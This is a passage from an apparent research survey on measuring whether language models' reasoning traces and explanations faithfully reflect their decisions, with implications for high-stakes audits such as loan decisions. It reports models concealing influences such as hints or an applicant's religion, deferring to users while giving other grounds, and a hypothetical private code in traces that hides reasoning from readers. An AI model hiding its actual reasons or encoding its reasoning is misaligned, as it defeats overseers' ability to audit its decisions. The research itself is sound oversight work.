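Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the answers without seeing the explanations, so these figures do not measure how much the explanations helped. Someone who saw only GPT-4's answer that BLTs were hard to find might have made the same prediction about pork belly.

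Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to longer answers in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, but their work has the same gap. Nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word, so they split each explanation into points, such as "include the key event", and checked whether the summary of a different article followed them. Human annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo followed 81% to 89% of the points in news summaries but only 51% to 59% in medical advice. Any competent summary would mention the key event, though, so an observer could probably have predicted some of the news results without the explanations. The medical figures are also less reliable, because the language model that split the explanations into points was correct only 57% of the time.

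### How much explanations add

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases, a persuasive detail in an explanation led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

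Language models gained far more from explanations than people did, about 31 points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. These averages also cover explanations by two other models, and some of the gain may come from guessing more often, since the observers could decline to predict an answer if they thought they lacked information. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that people will benefit from an explanation as much as a language model does.

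Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test, using only language models as observers. They asked 18 models for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation for real records, such as descriptions of heart patients and of employees who might leave their jobs, and also included moral dilemmas. For the changed input, they generally used another record from the same data that differed in at most two features, to keep the new case realistic. Five other language models then predicted the answers with and without the explanations, for 7,000 pairs of cases.

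For each of the 18 models, explanations raised observers' average accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But an observer who always knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for observers who read its explanations.

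The size of the gain depends on the observer as well as the explanation. With explanations, Qwen3 32B's prediction accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, tested on a smaller sample, gained less, rising from 79.4% to 84.2%, or 23%, because it predicted more answers correctly without help. Observers also tended to expect changes that didn't happen, and explanations reduced this error. When a model's answer had stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one.

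Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, did much worse than the average and led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

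Most of these results concern the explanation a model gives in its response to the user. For the Qwen3 models, Mayne and colleagues could also test the reasoning trace, and it was consistently less useful to the observers than the explanation. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the factors that mattered may have been harder to find in the traces. The models were also asked to explain themselves in the response but not in the trace.

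### Training models to be easier to predict

A measure that a computer can calculate can also serve as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for traces that help a simulator predict its answers. With hints, which they call cues, the training works like this:

1. The model answers a two-option question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
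2. The simulator reads the version with the cue, along with the model's trace and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence correctly, trying up to ten times until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. The process then repeats for up to six rounds.

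The score for the traces is √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of answers changed by the cue that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it classes correctly. Including specificity means a model can't do well by claiming that every cue influenced it. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the sentence task, training raised recall from 12% to 87%, with false alarms (unaffected answers classed as changed) below 3%. If false alarms were exactly 3% both before and after training, the score would rise from 34% to 92%. Across four sets of questions, the score rose by 31 to 48 points.

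In one test, a user described eating a donut that their husband had been saving, asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and added that they thought it was not. Before training, the model noted the user's view in its trace but justified agreeing on other grounds. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Training made the model more open about deferring to the user, but its answer did not change.

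The gains were much smaller, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". On two of the four sets of questions, accuracy improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, and the trace helped the simulator no more than before. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor target, since a lender's model that refused everyone would be perfectly predictable however bad its explanations were.

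Training on cues that favoured an answer also did little to raise the score on cues that argued against one. The score for Qwen3 235B rose from 34% to 72% on favourable cues but only from 53% to 57% on unfavourable ones. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between cues and the more varied changes. The models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence rather than to describe their decisions in general.

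Another training method, from *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same-input form of the test. It cuts a trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each part to other models, called listeners. The original model earns a reward when the listeners continue the reasoning to the answer it gave. Cutting the trace usually removes the final statement of the answer, which limits leakage. For Qwen3 14B, this reward alone raised hint disclosure by about 4 percentage points but lowered accuracy by about 3. When the researchers added separate training on correct answers, disclosure rose by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8.

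However, the listeners also see the question, and the reward doesn't account for what they would have answered without the trace. A model can therefore raise its reward by giving the answers its listeners would give anyway.

### Predicting without causing, and causing without predicting

An explanation can have high simulatability, meaning that it helps an observer predict the model's decisions, even if those decisions do not depend on it at all. Suppose a lender's model always refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of income, and gives this reason only after it has refused a loan. A reader can use the explanation to predict the model's other decisions, but the refusal cannot have depended on an explanation written after it.

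The same is true of real explanations. Chen and colleagues expected explanations written before the answer to be more precise than those written after it, since only the earlier ones could influence the answer, but they found no clear difference. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations written after the answer were very slightly more helpful to language models. So we can infer almost nothing from a good prediction score about whether a trace shaped the answer.

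The reverse can happen if a model uses words in a private sense, the possibility Siegel and colleagues raised. Suppose the lender's model writes "heron" when debts exceed 40% of income and "kestrel" otherwise, and decides by reading the word back. The decision depends entirely on the trace, but a reader who doesn't know the code learns nothing from it.

But an observer who saw enough of these traces alongside the decisions could work out the code. Hase and colleagues trained their simulator on the answers of the model it had to predict, so it could have learned such a code. Hase and Potts gave their simulator only instructions, so it had to rely more on the ordinary meanings of words. The same trace could therefore score well under the first study's design and badly under the second's. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's own parameters, which a computer can use to calculate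 every answer but a person can't read. If people are going to use the traces, the observers in the test should be people, or at least language models that researchers have checked against people.

An explanation can even help an observer when a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over up to three models from each family:

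| Model family | With its own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The explanations borrowed from other models provided about 90% of the benefit, even though they could not have caused the answers and the models that wrote them had no access to how the answering model had decided. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining 2 to 4 points to models' privileged knowledge of themselves. A model could have such knowledge without being able to observe its own computation. For example, if it has learned that education matters more than age in predicting income, that belief could guide both its decision and a separate explanation written later.

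### Does the objection to usefulness apply here?

Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging explanations by how well people perform with them. They use the example of their fictional system that highlights random words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. Someone who always accepts its answers will match that accuracy, but someone who reverses the answer whenever punctuation is highlighted will always be right. The highlights add 20 percentage points only because their plausibility is correlated with the system's accuracy.

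Highlights can still raise the observer's accuracy when the task is to predict the model's answer on the same input, although this test seems safer because the observer has to predict the model's mistakes too. An observer who knows the right answers can predict the right answer when words are highlighted and the wrong answer when punctuation is highlighted. Accuracy would again rise from 80% to 100%. The leakage correction would not remove this gain, because the highlights alone don't indicate whether the model answered yes or no.

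The trick fails when the observer has to predict how the system will answer a changed question. The observer already knows the original answer, and random highlights give no clue about which changes would alter it. Jacovi and Goldberg do not reject prediction as a test. They list asking people to simulate a model's decisions among the existing tests of faithfulness, but they don't endorse the assumption behind it, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

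A weaker version of their objection still holds. Models often decide for sensible reasons, so a sensible explanation can help an observer predict a model even if it doesn't come from that model's own reasoning. The borrowed explanations seem to have helped in this way. Subtracting their benefit would remove this effect but could also remove too much. For example, if two lenders' models both refuse an applicant because of debts, either model's explanation is true of both. The full gain therefore probably overstates how much a model's explanation reveals about its own decision, while the gain over borrowed explanations may understate it.

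An observer can also predict a model's answer wrongly when its explanation is accurate. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know what weight it would give for the dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues use this example, from earlier work, to argue against changing the input too much.

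The changes must also distinguish the stated reason from other possible reasons. If nearly everyone in one district has a low income, an observer given an explanation that cites income will correctly predict most decisions by a model that actually uses the district. The predictions will fail only for applicants who break the pattern, and real records contain few of them. Realistic test cases, which Mayne and colleagues prefer for good reasons, can therefore miss this kind of false explanation. An auditor who suspects that the model uses the district should also test applications in which the district changes and the income does not, even if such applicants are rare.

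## Do the measures agree?

Each measure of faithfulness changes one thing and observes another, so a trace can do well on one measure and badly on the next.

| Measure | What researchers change | What they observe | 0 means | 1 means | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace edits (cutting short, filler, planted mistakes) | The trace | Whether the answer changes | It never changes | It always changes | The model can answer without the trace, or the edited text is strange |
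| Unlearning | The model's knowledge of a step | Whether its answer without a trace changes | No step matters | At least one step matters | Longer traces pass more often by accident |
| Edited checklist | One entry in a structure the model wrote | Whether the decision follows the edit | It never does | It always does | The model applies the rule wrongly or corrects the entry |
| Disclosure rate | The prompt, by adding a hint | Whether the trace acknowledges the hint | It never does | It always does | Judges differ over what counts as acknowledgement |
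| Effect–mention correlation | Words or facts in the prompt | Whether explanations mention those with larger effects | Mentions are unrelated to effects | Mentions match effects | A good average hides a serious omission |
| Mediation fraction | The prompt and the trace, separately | How much of the effect passes through the trace | None | All | The total effect is small, or the two routes oppose each other |
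| Simulatability (normalised gain) | Usually the input | How well an observer predicts the answer | The explanation doesn't help | Predictions become perfect | Another model's explanation would help almost as much |

The last three can also be negative. Paraphrasing, the remaining trace edit, works in reverse.

### Re-scoring traces that failed the hint test

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed the hint test and scored them again in two other ways. They replaced each trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and they used unlearning to look for a step that the model relied on. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, when the hint was a professor's suggestion:

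| Questions | Failed the hint test | Answer changed with dots | Unlearning could examine | Had an influential step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 158 | 61 (39%) | 83 | 54 (65%) |
| OpenBookQA | 54 | 16 (30%) | 34 | 32 (94%) |
| StrategyQA | 68 | 12 (18%) | 56 | 47 (84%) |

Therefore, many traces that didn't acknowledge the professor affected the answer or contained knowledge the model relied on. The results don't contradict the hint test, which measures only whether a trace reports one particular influence.

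The last two columns cover only some of the traces, because unlearning requires the model to give the same answer with and without its trace. A trace passes the dots test only if the answer changes when its content is removed, so almost no trace should pass both tests. If none did on ARC-Easy, 115 of the 158 traces (73%) passed one or the other.

Other models gave weaker results or had fewer traces to examine. All 83 of the StrategyQA traces by Gemma 3 4B that failed the hint test also failed both of the other tests. On ARC-Easy, unlearning found an influential step in 34% of the Gemma traces it could examine, but unlearning a step also changed an average of 7.5% of the answers to other questions. If a trace has five steps and these side effects are independent, 32% of traces would pass by chance. The same calculation for Llama 3.2 3B gives 11%, far below the 65% in the table. For Llama 3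 8B, unlearning found an influential step in 25 of 28 ARC-Easy traces, but 318 had failed the hint test, and most of those were empty or contained no real text.

Zaman and Srivastava did not re-score the traces that passed the hint test, which would also be necessary to measure how far the tests agree. If replacing them with dots also changed the answer for 39% of those traces, the two tests would be unrelated. Llama 3.2 3B had only three such traces on ARC-Easy, too few to tell, but Gemma had 246.

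### Three ways to classify the same traces

Researchers can disagree even when they use the same test on the same traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer and classified each trace in three ways:

- Searching for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". This gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%.
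- Using the same patterns, then having three language models vote on the traces without a match. This gave 82.6%.
- Asking Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. This gave 69.7%, the figure Young also reported in *Lie to Me*.

The second and third methods agreed on 73.1% of traces. That sounds respectable, but two methods that both accept most traces will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

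κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the methods accepted traces independently at their own rates, they would agree on 0.826 × 0.697 + 0.174 × 0.303 = 62.8% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.731 − 0.628)/(1 − 0.628) = 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It varied widely between hints:

| What the hint said | Patterns and vote | Claude | κ |
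|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model had chosen this answer earlier | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Attached data list this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For the professor hint, the patterns and vote accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that they rejected. For the grader hint, the overall rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points, but the methods still disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces, or 19%.

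The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B ranked first of 12 by patterns and vote (98.9%) but seventh by Claude's judgements (68.3%). OLMo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, then writes that its own analysis leads to the same answer. Young considers both accepting and rejecting such a trace defensible. Rejecting it seems better for measuring disclosure. Young kept only cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, so most claims of reaching it independently were probably false. A mention is enough for an auditor who only wants leads. Young had no human labels to check either method against.

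The results for patterns alone are less reliable, because Young's breakdown by hint implies an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. The figures for the other two methods are consistent.

### Checking the measures against known cases

Measures could agree and all be wrong, so researchers also need test cases where they know which explanation is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed scoring measures on such cases by their diagnosticity, the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Random guessing would score 0.5.

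*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) created suitable pairs by editing what models treat as true. One edited copy of a model treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

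They tested seven measures on four tasks with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. None beat guessing on every task with both models. The table shows the four trace edits on two of the tasks:

| Edit | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Planted mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
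| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable, with scores significantly above 0.5 in five of eight comparisons, though never by much. Filler did best of all on fact-checking with Qwen but ranked most pairs in the wrong order with Gemma. The filler test replaces both explanations in a pair with the same dots, so it only compares how probable each explanation makes the answer, and an unfaithful explanation can score higher because it is more persuasive.

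Zaman and Srivastava also found that graded scores did far better than yes-or-no ones. For the filler measure on fact-checking with Qwen, diagnosticity fell from 0.824 to 0.008 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. But their formula gives no credit for ties, which are common with a yes-or-no measure because both explanations often get the same result. If all the other pairs were ties and each counted as half, the yes-or-no score would be 0.504, which would make the measure uninformative on these pairs rather than almost always wrong.

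The known cases are not fully certain either. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by adding facts to the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. As a check, they tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time on a task about analogies, where the edits contradicted well-known facts such as a country's capital. If a measure fails on the analogies, the error may therefore lie in the known cases rather than in the measure.

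Human judgements provide another standard. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the labels that experts gave to individual traces in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They calculated the chance that a measure would rank a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one, using 633 traces from two small models:

| Measure | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
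|---|---|
| Removing steps one at a time | 0.35 |
| Calling a trace unfaithful if its answer is wrong | 0.70 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to judge the trace | 0.77 |

Removing steps did worse than guessing at matching experts' judgements of faithfulness. Among traces with right answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.23 in traces experts had called faithful and 0.41 in those they had called post-hoc rationalisations. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer again without the missing step if it really solved the problem, but not if it only justified an answer.

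However, experts can't see how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg rejected human ratings as a test of faithfulness for this reason, and GPT-4o mini may do well here because it reads the same text the same way the experts do. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test with labels based on whether the model had switched to a hinted answer. Removing steps again did worse than guessing, with scores of 0.39 and 0.25 for the two models. But the traces they counted as genuine came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so removing a step would naturally leave those answers unchanged. Both results suggest that removing steps measures how much the answer depends on the trace, which can be low even when the trace is an accurate account.

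### Scoring only the correct answers

Two studies can use the same measure and classifier but still differ because they score different cases. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* calculates what happens when researchers leave out wrong answers. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly, and let A be 1 if its answer changes as it should when the researchers edit the problem. The score for correct cases minus the score for all cases is

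gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the model tends to succeed at both on the same problems. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of arithmetic problems correctly, and the covariance was 0.038, so the gap is 0.038/0.515, or 7.4 percentage points.

| Model | Problems | All cases | Correct cases only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 |
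| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 |

The gaps for V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 are each statistically significant, and so is the pooled result. Leaving out wrong answers moves V4 Pro from first place to third, although the differences between the top three are too small to rank them with confidence.

Part of the gap probably reflects arithmetic skill. The model solved the edited problem as a separate task, so a miscalculation counted as a failure to follow the edit. Differences in the number of steps in the problems accounted for 43% of the gap for GLM-5.3. The researchers also counted missing answers as failures. When they excluded these, the gaps shrank, but all four remained positive.

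The effect can be larger with other measures. In the *FaithCoT-Bench* data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 233 of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful (69%) had wrong answers. Experts labelled 74% of all traces faithful, compared with 86% of those with right answers. They may have judged traces more harshly when they knew the answers were wrong, which would inflate the difference.

The unlearning test and the hint test each keep only certain cases, chosen by different rules. A model's scores on them would therefore describe different parts of its behaviour even if both tests measured faithfulness in the same way.

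### Do the scores rise and fall together?

Measures agree most closely when they score the same edit in different ways. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of several languages, compared three ways of scoring how far an edit changes the answer. Every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.67, and two scores based on the answer's probability ranked the cases almost identically.

Measures that change different things agree much less. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal state into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. They compared the features active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

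Across five models and four sets of questions, the amount of overlap only weakly predicted this causal effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with about half of all cases. The same concepts can therefore be active in both runs without having much effect on the answer.

For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues also compared the causal effect with older measures on questions from LogiQA. The correlation was about 0.10 with the trace edits, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a measure that compares a trace with the model's internal connections. They think low correlations are natural because the measures test different things. That may be right, but the correlations would also be low if some of the measures were mostly noise.

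Training can provide stronger evidence because it shows whether raising one score raises another. Sun and colleagues found that training on one trace edit raised scores on other edits only somewhat more often than chance. They also compared the edits with unlearning. Training on an edit improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on unlearning improved other scores in 47 of 55. Those 55 cases cover the four edits and a fifth measure, which compares how much each part of the prompt contributes to the trace and to the answer. If the measures were unrelated, scores would improve in about half of the cases. Some of the improvement may come from training in general, since accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose in every case. Training on randomly chosen traces would show how much of the improvement does.

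Two of the edits, planting a mistake and paraphrasing, seem to conflict. Training models to change their answers after a planted mistake worsened their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. A model that reacts more strongly to altered text may also react to harmless rewording.

Merging models also improved some scores while worsening another. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on cutting short and another on filler, then merged them. The merged model's score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 for cutting short, from 0.15 to 0.38 for filler and from 0.10 to 0.23 for planted mistakes. Its paraphrasing score, for which 0 is ideal, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. Anyone who reported only the first three scores would have missed this small decline.

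### Noise, different properties or no single property

Noise certainly explains some of the disagreement. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, meaning how well each correlates with a repeat of itself, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Two measures of the same property would correlate at only 0.5 if each had a reliability of 0.5. Tests based on a single run can be very unreliable. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong at first but right when given a hint pointing to the correct answer. When they asked the model again without the hint, it solved 59% of them. Many of the changes they had attributed to the hint could therefore have happened without it.

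But random error should produce disagreements in both directions, so it can't explain why the patterns and vote accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected but rejected only two that Claude accepted. It also can't explain why removing steps ranked traces in the opposite order from experts. Noise alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.10 only if both measures were implausibly poor, with reliabilities of about 0.10.

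The measures may disagree systematically because they capture different properties. A trace can mention a professor but not the professor's influence on the answer, and an answer can depend on a trace that omits the hint. This would also explain why, in experiments by Jia and colleagues, the effect of blocking the trace ranked two models in the opposite order from their disclosure rates. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that researchers should evaluate the measures as a family, not treat them as interchangeable.

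This explanation could excuse any failure. If a new measure disagrees with all the others, its inventors can always say that it captures something new. They should have to name the property and show that the measure detects it in cases where it is known to be present. The trace edits mostly failed such a test in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, although they were designed for a slightly different task. The test was to identify which explanation matched a model's beliefs, whereas the edits measure whether an answer depends on the text.

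The most sceptical view is that there is no single property for the measures to capture. Young argues that faithfulness is a family of related concepts, and that a disclosure rate depends partly on the classifier. That is a good reason not to call a model "70% faithful", but researchers can still establish objective facts about it. They can replace the trace and see whether the answer changes, and they can check whether the trace contains the word "professor". Whether the trace presents the professor as a reason is more open to interpretation, but people can write down a rule and check how consistently judges apply it.

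The evidence best supports the explanation that the measures disagree partly because they capture different properties and partly because they are quite noisy. Researchers could estimate how much each cause contributes by running every measure twice on the same cases. If each measure's two sets of results agreed well with each other but poorly with those of other measures, the disagreement would mostly reflect different properties.

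### Which comparisons across papers are legitimate?

Figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both papers used the same measure, the same way of altering the trace or prompt, the same classifier and instructions, and the same rule for choosing cases. The questions should also be similar, since answers depend more on the trace when a task is hard. In Young's data, changing only the classifier moves DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate from 74.8% to 94.8%. This is another reason not to treat the rise from the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 as evidence of progress.

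Comparisons within one study are safer, but the result can still depend on the classifier. Models disclosed the professor hint much more often than the hint in attached data when disclosure was classified by patterns and vote (97.3% against 60.4%), but less often when Claude judged it (53.9% against 69.9%). Repeating a comparison with a second classifier would reveal this problem. Some results hold with both methods, such as ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash ranking last of the 12 models.

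When a paper reports a score only for correct answers, readers can still work out limits on the score for all answers. If a model's accuracy is P and its score on correct answers is F, its score on all answers must be between P × F and P × F + (1 − P). For GLM-5.3, this gives a range from 30% to 78%, which includes the true figure of 50.7% but is too wide to be much use. With an accuracy of 95%, the range would be only five points wide.

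Different measures can support the same general finding. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, while Du and colleagues had models continue from different points, and both found that the trace mattered more on harder problems. Their scores are on different scales and can't be averaged, but because the methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a flaw in either one.

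## What degree of dependence would be enough for a high-stakes audit

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. An auditor might want to know whether the model used a factor that the law forbids, whether the debts really led to the refusal, or what the model will do with the next applicant. These questions need different measures, and a reasoning trace good enough to answer one may be useless for another.

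### Three audit tasks

| Audit task | Question about the loan | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a forbidden factor | Did the applicant's religion affect the decision? | Disclosure | Change the religion. If the decision changes, check whether the trace gives religion as a reason |
| Confirming the stated grounds | Did the debts lead to the refusal? | Dependence | Change the debts and see whether the decision changes |
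| Predicting new cases | Would the model approve a similar applicant with lower debts? | Simulatability | Ask observers to predict decisions on changed applications, with and without the trace |

No degree of dependence on the stated reasoning is enough by itself to detect a forbidden factor, because the factor can affect the decision through what that reasoning says about income and debt.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. They looked for factors that moved decisions significantly in one direction but that the models' reasoning traces seldom gave as a reason. For each task, a language model read 30 of the applications, suggested factors that might matter, and then wrote pairs of applications that differed in one factor.

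In a test on 2,500 artificial loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

To confirm the stated grounds, an auditor should lower the debts in the application and let the model write a new trace. If the model still refuses, the debts were not necessary for the refusal, although they may have been one of several sufficient reasons. If the auditor lowers the debts only in the trace, the model can still read the original figure in the application. That edit tests whether the written reasoning led to the decision.

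The applicant has a more practical interest in the stated reasons. Someone told that their debts were too high may pay them down and apply again. If the model would approve 95 of every 100 applicants who did so, the explanation would be a reliable guide for those 95, and an auditor could set a minimum for this approval rate.

An auditor who uses a model's explanations to predict its answers in new cases needs to set a minimum accuracy for those predictions, as well as check that the explanations improve them. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2's explanations clearly helped observers predict its answers, but the observers who read them still got 18% of their predictions wrong.

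### How many decisions an auditor would miss

For forbidden factors, we can calculate how good disclosure has to be. Suppose forbidden factors drive a share b of decisions, the traces disclose them at rate v, and the auditor catches a disclosed factor at rate d. The share of all decisions in which the auditor misses a forbidden factor is

b(1 − vd)

If b is 2%, v is 90% and d is 95%, then 2,000 of every 100,000 decisions depend on a forbidden factor. The traces show this in 1,800 of them, and the auditor catches 1,710, which leaves 290 of the 2,000 undetected.

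Suppose we can accept at most 50 missed decisions in 100,000. Then 0.02(1 − vd) must be no more than 0.0005, so vd must be at least 0.975. Improving the traces alone could not achieve this, because an auditor who catches 95% of disclosed factors would still miss 100 decisions in 100,000 even if the traces disclosed every factor.

| Disclosure rate, v | Catch rate, d | Missed decisions in 100,000 |
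|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 1,240 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 670 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 290 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 40 |

Only the last row meets the limit. The best of the 12 models in Young's hint test had a disclosure rate of 89.9%, and the rate can be much lower for natural influences. If religion drove 3.7% of loan decisions and the traces disclosed it in 12.4% of those cases, an auditor who caught 95% of the disclosed cases would miss about 3,260 religion-driven decisions in every 100,000 loan decisions.

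The formula assumes that the auditor never catches an undisclosed factor, but a careful auditor may sometimes notice a strained argument and investigate. If this happens in a share e of the undisclosed cases, the missed share is b[1 − vd − (1 − v)e]. With e at 0.30, the 290 missed decisions fall to 230.

The answer also depends heavily on b, which the auditor usually doesn't know. If forbidden factors drove only 0.5% of decisions, a limit of 50 would require a vd of 0.90. To estimate b, the auditor has to change the forbidden factor in a sample of applications and see how many decisions change. This test doesn't require a trace. An auditor who could run it for every decision and every forbidden factor would have little reason to rely on traces for this task.

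### Setting the limit from the costs of error

The choice between reading traces and testing every decision directly gives one way to set the limit. Suppose direct testing costs c more per decision than reading the trace and finds every forbidden factor, and each missed decision does harm worth H. Relying on traces is then the better choice if the expected harm is no more than the saving:

b(1 − vd)H ≤ c

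which gives

vd ≥ 1 − c/(bH)

If the harm is $10,000 and direct testing costs an extra $5, the limit is 5/10,000, or 50 missed decisions in 100,000. With b at 2%, this again gives a minimum vd of 0.975. If the extra cost falls to $1, the limit falls to 10 in 100,000 and vd must be at least 0.995. Relying on a trace therefore requires a higher vd as direct testing gets cheaper.

False alarms raise the requirement further. Suppose the auditor also flags 3% of the decisions that don't rest on a forbidden factor, and each investigation costs $50. False alarms then cost an average of $1.47 per decision, which leaves $3.53 of the $5 saving to cover missed cases, and the minimum vd rises to 0.982. With the original rates, the auditor would flag 2,940 decisions wrongly and 1,710 rightly, so most flags would be false. Flagging every trace that mentions religion might raise d but would probably produce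 more false alarms.

No audit method is certain to find every case of discrimination, so a regulator has to decide how many undetected cases a method may leave. Some people will object to setting that limit by putting a price on discrimination, and a regulator may decide that no saving justifies discrimination. The formula for missed decisions works the same way wherever the limit comes from.

### The auditor can be the weak link

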